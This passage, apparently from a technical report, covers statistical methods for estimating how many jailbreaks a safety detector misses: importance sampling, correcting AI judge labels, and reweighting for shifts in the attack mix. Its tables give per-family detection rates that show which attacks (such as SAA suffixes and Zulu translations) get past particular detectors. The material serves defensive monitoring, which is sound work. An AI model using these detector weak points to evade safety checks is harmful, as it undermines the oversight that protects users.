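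After 2,000 labels, the adaptive method had the lowest or joint-lowest mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) on six of the seven collections. On one set of product listings, random sampling and stratified sampling both had at least ten times the error of the importance-sampling methods. The stratified sampling gave each stratum labels in proportion to its size, so its result isn't evidence against the allocations in the previous section. When the classifier's scores were already accurate, the adaptive method was little better than using fixed probabilities.

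In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) aimed to use even fewer labels, under 300. Their method starts with a batch of 10 labels and doubles the batch size each time. After each batch, it uses the labels to recalibrate the scores, converting each into an estimated probability, and then chooses the next batch. The main test treated each of 1,000 image categories as a separate detection task. The collection contained more than a million images, and at most 0.1% of them belonged to any one category.

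With fewer than 100 labels, the mean squared error of the F1 estimate was below 0.01, which means a typical error of less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Competing methods needed up to ten times as many labels for the same accuracy. Importance sampling without recalibration and recalibration with random sampling were both less accurate than importance sampling with recalibration. Below 100 labels, recalibration with random sampling was no better than random sampling alone.

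Poms and colleagues also reused labels chosen for one image model to evaluate a different one, and the mean squared error at most doubled. An operator who replaces a detector can likewise reuse the labels and update only the flags, because the weights depend only on how the operator drew the exchanges.

For rare categories, their method samples only from the highest-scoring inputs, a shortcut that would be dangerous for jailbreaks. The number of inputs eligible for sampling rises from batch to batch in proportion to the number of flagged inputs. In the example, where the detector flagged 5,000 exchanges, five batches and 310 labels would reach only about the 90,000 highest scores. Any attack with a lower score would have q(x) = 0. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction can undersample missed positives, but found that it reduced variance by far more than it increased bias. That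 is a reasonable trade-off for photographs, because most pictures of a rare category score fairly high.

Adapting can also reinforce a mistake. If the first batches contain no low-score attacks, the model lowers p(x) for low scores, and later batches include even fewer low-score prompts. The theory guarantees that the estimate eventually converges, but this may take far more labels than the operator can buy. Drawing a fixed share of every batch uniformly at random keeps the chance of sampling any region from falling to zero.

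### Importance sampling within strata

Many companies order labels in one batch and cannot update the probabilities along the way. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, propose a method for this situation:

1. Divide the inputs into strata, for example by model version or predicted class.
2. Give each stratum a share of the labels equal to its share of the inputs.
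3. Within each stratum, draw inputs with probability proportional to a power of a score that suggests an error.
4. Weight each label by the inverse of its probability, and calculate an error rate for the stratum.
5. Average the strata's error rates, weighted by their shares of the inputs.

In plain importance sampling, the number of labels in each stratum varies by chance, which adds noise if the strata have different error rates. Fixing those numbers removes this noise. But if they are set in proportion to stratum size, large strata with few errors may get more labels than they would under plain importance sampling.

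Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on six collections with known labels, estimating the classifier's overall error rate rather than its recall. The table shows how many times larger the mean squared error was with random sampling. A value of 9 means random sampling would need about nine times as many labels to be as accurate.

| Collection | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Both combined |
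|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Company's own data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The gains were largest where errors were rare. On the breast cancer data, where the scores predicted errors poorly, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata offset the loss. The evidence for combining importance sampling with strata is weaker on the collections with the fewest errors. On the digits, 8.97 is not clearly better than 7.84, because the standard errors are 0.55 and 0.70. On the company's data, with 2,500 labels, the combination did no better than importance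 sampling alone.

The published proof of when the combination beats plain importance sampling also has a gap. It assumes that the average weighted result in a stratum equals the stratum's error rate, which is true only if the sampler already gives each stratum its proportional share of draws. Neither the simulations nor the method's lack of bias depends on the proof.

Adaptive sampling did better than the combined method on the digits data, with values of 10.31 at 100 labels and 12.82 at 1,400. On the breast cancer data with 50 labels, it reached only 1.22, probably because it had so few labels to learn from.

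An operator who wants to estimate recall would need to change the second step if the strata are score bands. In the example, proportional shares would give the flagged exchanges 5 of the 10,000 labels and the near misses 95. The operator could give those bands more labels without biasing the totals, or use strata that cut across the scores, such as products or languages. Errors are also rarer in the example, where missed attacks among the near misses make up one in every 10,500 exchanges, than for the company's classifier, which made about one error in every 227 inputs.

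### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Dobi and colleagues describe an importance-sampling system that Pinterest has run every day for more than a year. It measures the share of views that went to prohibited content. Each item's sampling weight is

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models, but it only affects which items enter the sample. A language model assigns the labels, and people check some of them. The small constant keeps q(x) above zero for every item. Items without a score, such as new uploads, get a typical score for the day, so they still have a reasonable chance of being selected.

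Pinterest uses between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day in each of three policy areas. Using the risk scores raised the share of prohibited items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest can typically detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% between one week's average and another's. It keeps its actual rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check how rare the content is or how wide the intervals are.

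A sample with more positives does not always give a better estimate. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and sampled 10,000 to label, with sampling probabilities based on the risk score raised to different powers.

| Power of the risk score | Violations in the sample | Effective sample size | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | Not stated | About 1.9 |
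| 1 | 1.9% | 43% of labels | 1.0 |
| 2 | Not stated | 8% of labels | About 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | About 1% of labels | 2.9 |

At the fourth power, a fifth of the sample were violations, yet the interval was wider than with no risk scores at all. A few low-scoring items had such large weights that they dominated the estimate. (These powers are not comparable with the square root in the formula for q(x), because the simulated scores were not probabilities.)

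The effective sample size in the table is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. It falls when a few weights dominate, but other problems may not affect it. When the researchers made the risk scores less informative, the sample contained fewer violations and the interval became 63% wider, but the effective sample size hardly changed. Pinterest therefore also monitors the number of violations in the sample. The operator of a jailbreak detector should do the same and have a second reviewer check any attack with an unusually large weight.

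Pinterest's small constant keeps the estimate unbiased but limits the weights much less than drawing a share of the sample by views alone would. In the simulation, the constant was one in a million, so an item with a risk score of zero would count about 200,000 times as much as in a sample drawn only by views. If 10% of the sample were drawn by views alone, the item would count at most ten times as much.

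The system measures prevalence but not recall. Someone running a jailbreak detector could estimate both from one sample by recording whether the detector had flagged each exchange.

### Attackers who change their behaviour

None of these studies tested adversaries who change their behaviour. The fraudsters in Marchant and Rubinstein's card data presumably wanted to avoid detection, but the transactions were a fixed record, so they could not react to the classifier under test. The image and digit collections had no adversaries. People who post prohibited content on Pinterest may well adapt to its enforcement, but Dobi and colleagues do not report how that affected their estimates.

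Their simulation of worsening risk scores comes closest to such a test. Even in its most severe version, violations still scored higher on average than other items (0.50 versus 0.29). The scores became less helpful, but the estimates remained nearly unbiased. Attackers who keep rewriting a prompt until the detector passes it could reverse this pattern, so that missed attacks score lower than ordinary requests. A sampler that relied on those scores would then select missed attacks less often than ordinary requests, and could do worse than random sampling.

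The tenfold savings are therefore a poor guide to what to expect for jailbreaks. The operator can lower the risk by basing p(x) on something attackers cannot test against, such as a second detector in shadow deployment. But detectors tend to miss the same attacks, so the operator still needs the uniform share.

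## Errors in the labels

The estimates so far have treated every label as correct. When attacks are very rare, a small share of wrong labels can outnumber the real attacks. The problem grows when a company uses a judge, a language model that labels exchanges in place of people, because it can label far more than people could check. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's judge handles over a million items a day at about a twentieth of the cost of human review.

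### One wrong label in a thousand

A judge's sensitivity is the share of attacks that it labels as attacks, and its specificity is the share of benign inputs that it labels as benign. Suppose the operator runs a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% on the 9.9 million low-score exchanges from the earlier example, 990 of which are attacks.

The judge finds 891 of the attacks. It also labels about 9,900 benign exchanges as attacks, so it counts about 10,790 attacks in total, eleven times the true number. With 2,000 caught attacks and 950 near misses, the detector's true FNR is 49%, but an operator who trusted the judge's count would report 85%.

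The attacks that the judge misses matter much less. Dobi and colleagues give the relative error in the measured share of attacks as

relative error = (1 − specificity) / prevalence − (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

In the example, the error is +990%. Lowering the judge's sensitivity to 50% would change the error only to +950%, while halving its false positives instead would cut it to +490%. Pinterest therefore tunes its judge's instructions mainly to avoid false positives.

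People make the same kind of mistake. If reviewers wrongly marked one benign exchange in 1,000 as an attack, they would find about seven false attacks in the sample of 7,000 low-score exchanges, which would scale up to 9,900. People do worse on hard cases. Pinterest compared several labellers with its policy experts' decisions. In one policy area, a single trained reviewer had an FPR 2.7 percentage points higher than a majority vote of three language models, so the reviewer wrongly marked at least 2.7% of the harmless items. These items were probably harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

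### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the operator knows the judge's error rates, simple algebra removes the bias. The judge's positives are either real attacks or false alarms, so

share judged attacks = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

This is the identity for the flag rate again, with the judge in place of the detector. Solving it for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after two epidemiologists who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

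prevalence = (share judged attacks + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the judge labels 0.10899% of the exchanges as attacks. Subtracting the 0.1% false-alarm rate leaves 0.00899%, and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.01%, or 990 attacks.

The operator has to estimate both error rates from a calibration set, a set of inputs labelled by both people and the judge. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration labels. Their intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the judge's raw labels almost never did. On real comparisons of chatbots' answers, their intervals were again reliable but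 were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Such a width is tolerable for a quantity near 50% but useless for one near 0.01%. Suppose the operator measures the judge's specificity on 5,000 benign inputs. The standard error is

√(0.001 × 0.999 / 5,000) = 0.045 percentage points

On average the judge will wrongly mark five of the 5,000 inputs, so the 95% margin is about 0.09 percentage points, nine times the prevalence the operator is trying to measure. This table shows what happens if the count is off by one, even when the judge's sensitivity is known exactly.

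| False alarms among 5,000 benign inputs | Estimated specificity | Corrected number of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.92% | 3,190 |
| 5 | 99.90% | 990 |
| 6 | 99.88% | −1,210 |

The operator would need about 1.9 million benign calibration inputs to estimate the number of attacks to within 50%. If people labelled random low-score exchanges without using the judge, about 154,000 labels would give the same precision.

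Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. For a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and very rare attacks, the judge's FPR must be below about 0.7 times the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.01%, that allows at most one false alarm in about 14,000 benign inputs. None of the seven judges they assessed on the chatbot comparisons met the condition, even though positives were common there. One judge did meet it on an easier benchmark.

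Pinterest applies the correction only when the judge's FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change Pinterest wants to detect. In the example, the FPR is 92% of the measured prevalence, so the correction is clearly needed, but 5,000 benign inputs are too few to make it.

### Two-phase labelling

Most of the judge's positives are wrong, but there are few enough of them for people to check. In two-phase labelling, the judge labels everything first, and then people review its positives, or a random sample of them, together with a random sample of its negatives:

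attacks = judge's positives × share that people confirm + judge's negatives × share that people find to be attacks

Suppose reviewers can label 7,000 of the low-score exchanges. They label 2,000 of the judge's 10,790 positives and confirm about 165 attacks, which implies about 890 attacks among the positives, with a standard error of 60. They label 5,000 of the judge's negatives and almost certainly find no attacks, since there are only 99 among nearly 9.9 million exchanges. The estimated FNR is 48%, close to the true 49%. Without the judge, reviewers labeling 7,000 random low-score exchanges would have had an even chance of finding no attacks.

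The operator can save money by running the judge on a random million of the exchanges. The judge would label about 1,090 of them as attacks, and people could review every one. They would confirm about 90, which again implies about 890 attacks, with a standard error of roughly 94.

This method no longer needs an estimate of the judge's specificity, because people remove the false alarms directly. But the judge is in effect a second detector that divides the low-score stratum, and it has the same limitation as the first. If reviewers find no attacks in 5,000 of the judge's negatives, the rest could still contain about 5,900, and the FNR could be as high as 80%.

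Two-phase labelling also treats the reviewers' decisions as correct. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 2% of the judge's false alarms, they would add about 200 attacks to the estimate. Wrongly labelling one of the 5,000 negatives as an attack would add nearly 2,000. When its measured rate jumps, Pinterest runs the judge again on the same items and sends the positives that most influence the estimate to policy experts. Rechecking positives makes sense when attacks are rare, but it cannot find an attack that a reviewer has labelled benign.

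### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses people to measure the judge's average error and then subtracts it. With labels of 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign exchange,

share of attacks = average judge label on all exchanges + average of (human label − judge label) on a random sample

If the judge labels too many exchanges as attacks, the second average is negative and lowers the total. The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is, provided that the sample is random and the human labels are correct. This method doesn't require estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

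The drawback is noise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the estimate. When the judge has labelled a very large number of exchanges, it is almost exactly

variance ≈ share of exchanges on which the judge and people disagree / number of human labels

With human labels alone, the variance is about the prevalence divided by the number of labels, so PPI helps only if disagreements are rarer than attacks. In the example, the judge and the human labelers disagree on one exchange in 990, while only one in 10,000 is an attack, so adding the judge makes the variance ten times larger.

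A refinement called PPI++ reduces the judge's influence when its labels are poor:

share of attacks = average human label + λ × (average judge label on all exchanges − average judge label on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.08. The table compares the methods when people provide 7,000 labels and the true number of attacks is 990.

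| Method | Standard error, in attacks |
|---|---|
| Human labels on a random sample | 1,180 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with sensitivity known | 4,160 |
| PPI | 3,760 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 1,140 |
| Two-phase labelling (2,000 positives, 5,000 negatives) | 450 |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that no method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ when the sample is random and the judge gives yes-or-no labels. Here, PPI++ with the best λ improves precision only as much as about 560 extra human labels would. Two-phase labelling improves it much more because it uses the judge's labels to choose which exchanges people read.

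The true standard error is 450, but an operator would usually calculate one of about 60, because about 95% of samples would contain no attacks among the judge's negatives. PPI++ has a similar problem. If the random sample contains no attacks, the calculated λ is zero, and so are the estimate and its standard error.

Dividing each difference between a human and a judge label by the exchange's probability of selection allows PPI to be used with the unequal sampling of the previous section. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) develop a version that chooses exchanges one at a time, favours those on which the model is least certain, and updates the model as labels arrive. Their first formula sometimes underestimated the variance when there were few labels, so they added a correction. Across eight datasets, their method usually needed fewer labels than an earlier adaptive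 one, but simpler methods, including uniform sampling, sometimes did better.

Reusing labels, or having too few, can make PPI's intervals much too narrow. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that errors look too small if the same data are used both to train the predictor and to correct it. Its example is house prices, but the same problem arises when an operator keeps rewording a judge's instructions until the judge does well on a labelled set. The operator then needs fresh labels for the correction. In simulations with few labels, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also found that standard intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. Fitting the predictor on one part of the labelled data and correcting it on another largely fixed this.

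The other mistake is to treat near-copies as independent. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested PPI++ on video frames from the same broadcasts, which are very similar. Intervals calculated without accounting for this similarity were a sixth to a third as wide as they should have been and contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of trials. Copies of one jailbreak template are probably just as similar, and a judge that mislabels one will usually mislabel them all.

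### Reusing last month's corrections

Human labels are expensive, so an operator may want to correct this month's judge labels with last month's calibration. Suppose the number of attacks among the low-score exchanges triples to 2,970, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge's positives rise only from 10,790 to about 12,570, because most of them are false alarms. Even if last month's figures were exact, the methods would give different answers:

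| Figure carried over from last month | Estimated attacks (true number 2,970) |
|---|---|
| Shares of judge's positives and negatives that are attacks (two-phase) | 1,140 |
| Average difference between human and judge labels (PPI) | 2,770 |
| Judge's sensitivity and specificity (Rogan–Gladen) | 2,970 |

The judge's precision, the share of its positives that are real attacks, changes with prevalence, so an estimate that uses the old precision misses most of the increase. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and recommend Rogan–Gladen for this reason. With any of the methods, an operator can avoid the problem by reviewing a new sample every month.

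The Rogan–Gladen correction fails if the judge's error rates change. If new attacks cut the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 45%, the estimate would be half the true number of attacks. If the judge's false positive rate rose from 0.10% to 0.11%, the estimate would be about 1,100 attacks too high, and the operator would need a very large calibration set to detect so small a change.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one calibration set for two language models can reverse a comparison between them. On biology exam questions, the judges' error rates depended heavily on which model had written the answers. When the comparison assumed equal error rates, the better model was ranked worse with apparent confidence. The same could happen to an operator who compares jailbreak success before and after a model update but calibrates the judge only on the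 old model's responses.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, because the correction magnifies errors when this number is small. That is good advice, but a high value does not guarantee a useful corrected count when attacks are rare. The judge in the example has a value of 0.899, far above those of the judges in Fiedler's exam tests, but its corrected count is still almost useless with 5,000 benign calibration inputs.

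### What audits of jailbreak data found

Labels in public collections are often worse than those in the example. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 responses that HarmBench, a widely used test of harmful behaviour, had marked as harmful. Only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The exact 95% interval for that share is 2% to 20%, so even this small audit shows that most such positives would fail the stricter standard. The audit does not measure a false-positive rate, because it covered only responses already marked harmful and some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm.

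The same caution applies to JailbreakHub, the collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites that Piet and colleagues relabelled. Starting with 2,674 supposed jailbreaks, they removed 1,036 with keyword rules, checked the rest by hand and kept 900, although the two groups of reusable exploits described in the first section add up to 938. Many of the rejected prompts were single-purpose jailbreaks, so much of the drop from 2,674 to 900 comes from a narrower definition of a jailbreak. But a detector that caught all 900 reusable jailbreaks and none of the others would have an FNR of 0% on the relabelled data and 66% on the original.

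Errors in the benign labels may matter more, because operators use benign data to set thresholds. Piet and colleagues took nearly 20,000 WildChat prompts as benign examples, generated a response to each with a Mistral model, and automatically checked the responses for toxic content. They read the 1,200 prompts whose responses failed the check and found 54 jailbreaks, about 0.27% of the collection. The true number is probably higher, since they did not read the prompts whose responses passed.

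Suppose a detector has a true FPR of 0.1% and catches all 54 mislabelled attacks. On the uncorrected data, it would flag those attacks and about 20 benign prompts, for a measured FPR of 0.37%. An operator who raised the threshold until the measured FPR was 0.1% would lose detections because attacks had been labelled benign. Labelling the highest-scoring prompts first, as with recent traffic, would prevent most of this error.

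### When the judge and the detector share blind spots

A judge, like a second detector, may miss the same attacks as the detector being evaluated. A prompt written to mislead one language model may also mislead the model that judges it. Piet and colleagues screened the model's responses to choose which prompts to examine for new jailbreaks. They had considered screening with their own detector, but rejected the idea because it would overlook the attacks that the detector misses.

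Suppose the operator measures the judge's sensitivity on attacks that the detector caught, since those are the easiest to collect, and gets 95%, but the judge's sensitivity on the 990 low-score attacks is only 30%. Even if the judge's specificity were known exactly, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give about 310 attacks, and the detector's FNR would appear to be 39% instead of 49%. Two-phase labelling would do no better on average if it used only the judge's positives. The other 693 attacks would be among the judge's negatives, and a random sample of 5,000 negatives would have a 70% chance of containing no attacks.

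Shared false alarms also make the detector look better. In the earlier sample of 1,000 flagged exchanges, people found 600 benign. If a judge repeated the detector's mistake on 200 of those and called them attacks, the estimated FPR would fall from 0.030% to 0.020%. The estimated number of caught attacks would rise from 2,000 to 3,000, which would lower the estimated FNR as well. A judge with a specificity of 99.9% on ordinary traffic can easily make this many errors on flagged exchanges, because the benign exchanges that get flagged are the ones that most resemble attacks.

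The operator should measure the judge's error rates separately for exchanges the detector flagged, those it nearly flagged and those it scored low. Dobi and colleagues draw their validation items from the same weighted sample as the items they measure, because a test set chosen for convenience would give the wrong error rates if the judge does worse on risky content. A judge that reads both the prompt and the response is less likely to repeat the mistakes of a detector that reads only the prompt. People still have to label a random sample of the exchanges that both the judge and the detector passed.

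## Reweighting old attack labels to a new mix of attacks

An operator can reuse old labelled attacks after the mix of attacks changes if the detector still misses the same proportion of each family. The overall FNR is the average of the families' FNRs, weighted by their shares of attacks, so the operator then needs only the new shares. The table applies two invented mixes to detection rates that Tehabsim and colleagues measured for the MTK detector on Llama 2, with a threshold calibrated on ToxicChat for a nominal FPR of 5%. AutoDAN attacks are templates that a program has evolved, PAIR attacks are prompts that a second language model has refined, and SAA is the suffix family whose detection rate jumped after a small change in the threshold.

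| Family | FNR | Share in first mix | Adds to FNR | Share in second mix | Adds to FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 6.4% | 60% | 3.8 points | 10% | 0.6 points |
| SAA | 88.6% | 10% | 8.9 points | 60% | 53.2 points |
| PAIR | 23.2% | 30% | 7.0 points | 30% | 7.0 points |
| All attacks | | | 20% | | 61% |

The FNR triples although the detector and its threshold have not changed. Each family's rate comes from 500 prompts, so if the families' shares are known, the standard error for the second mix is about one percentage point. The threshold matters far more than this sampling error, since the second mix would have an FNR below 8% at the slightly lower threshold where MTK caught every SAA attack.

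### Detection rates by family

MTK is weak against different attacks depending on which language model's signals it reads. This table shows the share of attacks it caught at the same nominal FPR of 5%.

| Family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu (requests translated into Zulu) | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
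| DrAttack (requests split into parts) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Average of all twelve families | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

The averages in the last row also assume a mix, one where each family makes up a twelfth of attacks, and real attackers have no reason to follow it. Some families also have too few prompts for a reliable rate. For example, on Llama 2, MTK caught 14 of 19 prompts in one group of persuasive paraphrases, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate there is 49% to 91%.

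Even the choice of detector can depend on the mix. Windowed perplexity, the simple detector of improbable text, caught only 25% of attacks on Llama 2 when averaged over the families, but it caught all the SAA attacks. If the other eleven families are equally common, it catches more attacks than MTK once SAA exceeds about a third of the total. (Its measured FPR was slightly higher, at 6.0%.)

The detection rate for each attack family has to be measured at the threshold the operator uses. With a nominal false positive rate of 1%, MTK's average detection rate on Llama 2 fell from 57.0% to 12.5%, and it caught no SAA attacks. None of the four detectors that use internal signals averaged more than 41.6% on any model.

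Updating the detector can change every family's rate, even those the update did not target. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples, half of them malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA attacks and reset the threshold. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. If those eleven are equally common, the replacement lowers the overall FNR only when SAA makes up more than about 5.5% of attacks. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%, so under the same assumption it raises the overall FNR whatever SAA's share of attacks.

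### Estimating the new mix from caught attacks

The attacks the detector caught are the easiest to count, but they overrepresent the families it detects most often. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in a month, in the proportions of the second mix, and reviewers sort the caught ones by family. The operator can estimate the number of attacks in each family by dividing the number caught by the detection rate for that family.

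| Family | Attacks caught | Share of caught attacks | Detection rate | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 94 | 24% | 93.6% | About 100 |
| SAA | 68 | 17% | 11.4% | About 600 |
| PAIR | 230 | 59% | 76.8% | About 300 |

An operator who used each attack type's share of the caught attacks as the mix would report an FNR of 31%. Dividing the number of caught attacks of each type by the detection rate for that type gives a total of about 1,000 attacks. The detector caught 392 of these, so the correct FNR is 61%.

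The division also magnifies errors. The estimate of 600 SAA attacks has a relative standard error of about 17%, because both the 68 catches and the detection rate are subject to chance. On Llama 3, MTK caught only one of 500 SAA test prompts, or 0.2%, so each catch would represent 500 attacks. The exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.005% to 1.1%, so one catch could represent from 90 to nearly 20,000 attacks. Catching none would not rule out hundreds of attacks, since at a 0.2% detection rate MTK would miss all of 500 attacks 37% of the time.

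The error is worse when attacks within a family become harder to detect, because the estimated FNR can fall while the true FNR rises. Suppose SAA attackers find wording that halves the detection rate to 5.7%, and the operator doesn't know. The detector now catches 34 SAA attacks instead of 68. The operator divides 34 by the old detection rate and estimates 300 SAA attacks instead of 600. The estimated FNR falls from 61% to 49%, while the true FNR rises to 64%.

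Missed attacks found in a stratified sample are a useful check. If reviewers also sort these attacks by family and weight them to account for how they were sampled, the operator can estimate the mix without relying on old detection rates.

### Inverting a confusion matrix

Reviewers may confirm attacks without sorting them by family. A classifier can sort them, but its mistakes will make its raw counts wrong.

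*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to correct the counts. The method assumes label shift, where the share of each class changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, during a pneumonia outbreak, more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms. For jailbreaks, the classes can be attack families.

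Under label shift, the classifier confuses the families as often as it used to. The share it sorts into family i is therefore

share sorted into i = sum over families j of (chance that an attack from j is sorted into i × share of j)

The operator measures these chances on old labelled attacks and arranges them in a grid called a confusion matrix. Each family gives one equation, and the operator solves the equations together for the new shares by multiplying the observed shares by the inverse of the matrix.

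Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of templates and labels the other 10% as suffixes. It recognises 80% of suffixes and labels the other 20% as templates. It sorts 34% of the new attacks into templates. If t is the true share of templates, then

0.34 = 0.9 × t + 0.2 × (1 − t)

so t is 20%. With two classes, this is the Rogan–Gladen correction again. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but the method needs three other assumptions:

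- **Attacks within each family look the same as before.** If people translate old templates into another language, the classifier may start to sort them differently, and the old matrix no longer applies.
- **Every family in the new data also appears in the old labels.** The equations have no term for an unseen family, so they divide its attacks among the known ones.
- **The classifier can tell the families apart.** If it sorted 55% of templates and 45% of suffixes into templates, an error of one percentage point in the observed share would shift the estimate by ten points. If it sorted both families identically, the equations would have no unique solution.

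An operator could apply the method to all traffic, without reviewers, by including benign inputs as another class. But a small error in the measured false-alarm rate would then outweigh the real attacks, as it did when correcting a judge's labels.

Amazon plans to use the two-class version to monitor errors in product listings, which are much more common than attacks. In *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues measure a classifier's TPR and FPR in an initial audit and apply them to later months. They tested the method on simulated catalogues of one million products, where between 1.25% and 33.75% of customers' attention went to defective listings. With audits of 1,000 products, the classifier's raw counts were up to 350% too high, while the best corrected estimates were off by less than about 6% on average.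 The simulations changed how common defects were between the initial audit and the later date, which is the kind of change the method can handle.

Sadinle and colleagues plan to check whether the error rates have changed by repeating the audit monthly at first, then less often if repeated tests find no difference. This is sensible, but a small audit can easily miss a large change. If each audit includes 100 defective listings and the classifier's TPR is about 50%, the test would miss a 14-percentage-point change in TPR about half the time. An audit of random chatbot traffic would contain far fewer than 100 attacks.

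### Estimating the mix by expectation–maximisation

A classifier's probabilities contain more information than its final choices. A prompt that is 95% likely to be a template should count for more than one that is 55% likely. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm uses these probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the standard version, which dates from 2002:

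1. Start with the old share of each family as a guess at the new one.
2. For each new attack, multiply the classifier's probability for each family by the guessed share divided by the old share. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Average the rescaled probabilities over all the new attacks to get a better guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose templates and suffixes were equally common when the operator measured the classifier above. An attack it classified as a template then had an 82% chance of being one (0.9 / 1.1), and an attack it classified as a suffix had an 11% chance of being a template (0.1 / 0.9). If it classifies 34% of new attacks as templates, the first estimate of the share of templates is 0.34 × 82% + 0.66 × 11%, or 35%. Repeating the calculation with each new estimate gives 28%, 25% and 23%, and the estimates settle at 20%, the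 same answer as the matrix gave.

EM also assumes label shift, and it needs the classifier's probabilities to be right. If the same classifier were overconfident and reported 99% and 1% instead of 82% and 11%, EM's estimates would settle at 34%, the same as the uncorrected count. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that EM converges on the true shares if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. It also finds that EM's mean squared error can be two to ten times lower than the matrix method's, because the matrix method loses information by sorting each input into a single class.

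Those experiments used artificial data and small images. A classifier of attack families may be well calibrated on last year's attacks but overconfident on this year's, and the operator cannot recalibrate it without new labels. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) also warns that recalibrating a poor classifier only partly solves the problem.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes a method that needs a weaker form of calibration. The method first counts the inputs that the classifier is most confident about, then adjusts the rest one at a time. It consistently beat EM on two collections of small images. But it assumes that confident predictions are almost always right, and an attack written to resemble another family, or a harmless request, could easily violate that assumption.

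### Weighting old inputs to resemble new ones

Families are a coarse way to describe attacks, and the operator may not know which families matter. The operator can instead weight individual inputs so that the old collection resembles new traffic. This assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but a given input is as likely to be an attack as before.

As with an old calibration set, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can supply the importance weights. By Bayes' rule,

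weight = (chance that the input is new / chance that it is old) × (number of old inputs / number of new inputs)

Suppose the operator mixes 20,000 old labelled inputs with 100,000 new unlabelled ones. If the classifier gives an old input a 95% chance of being new, the odds are 19 and the weight is 19 × 20,000/100,000, or 3.8. If the chance is five in six, the share of new inputs in the mixture, the weight is 1. The FNR on new traffic is then the total weight of the missed attacks divided by the total weight of all attacks.

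The old collection has to include benign inputs. If it contained only attacks, the classifier would mostly learn to tell attacks from ordinary traffic, and the old attacks that looked most like harmless requests would get the largest weights.

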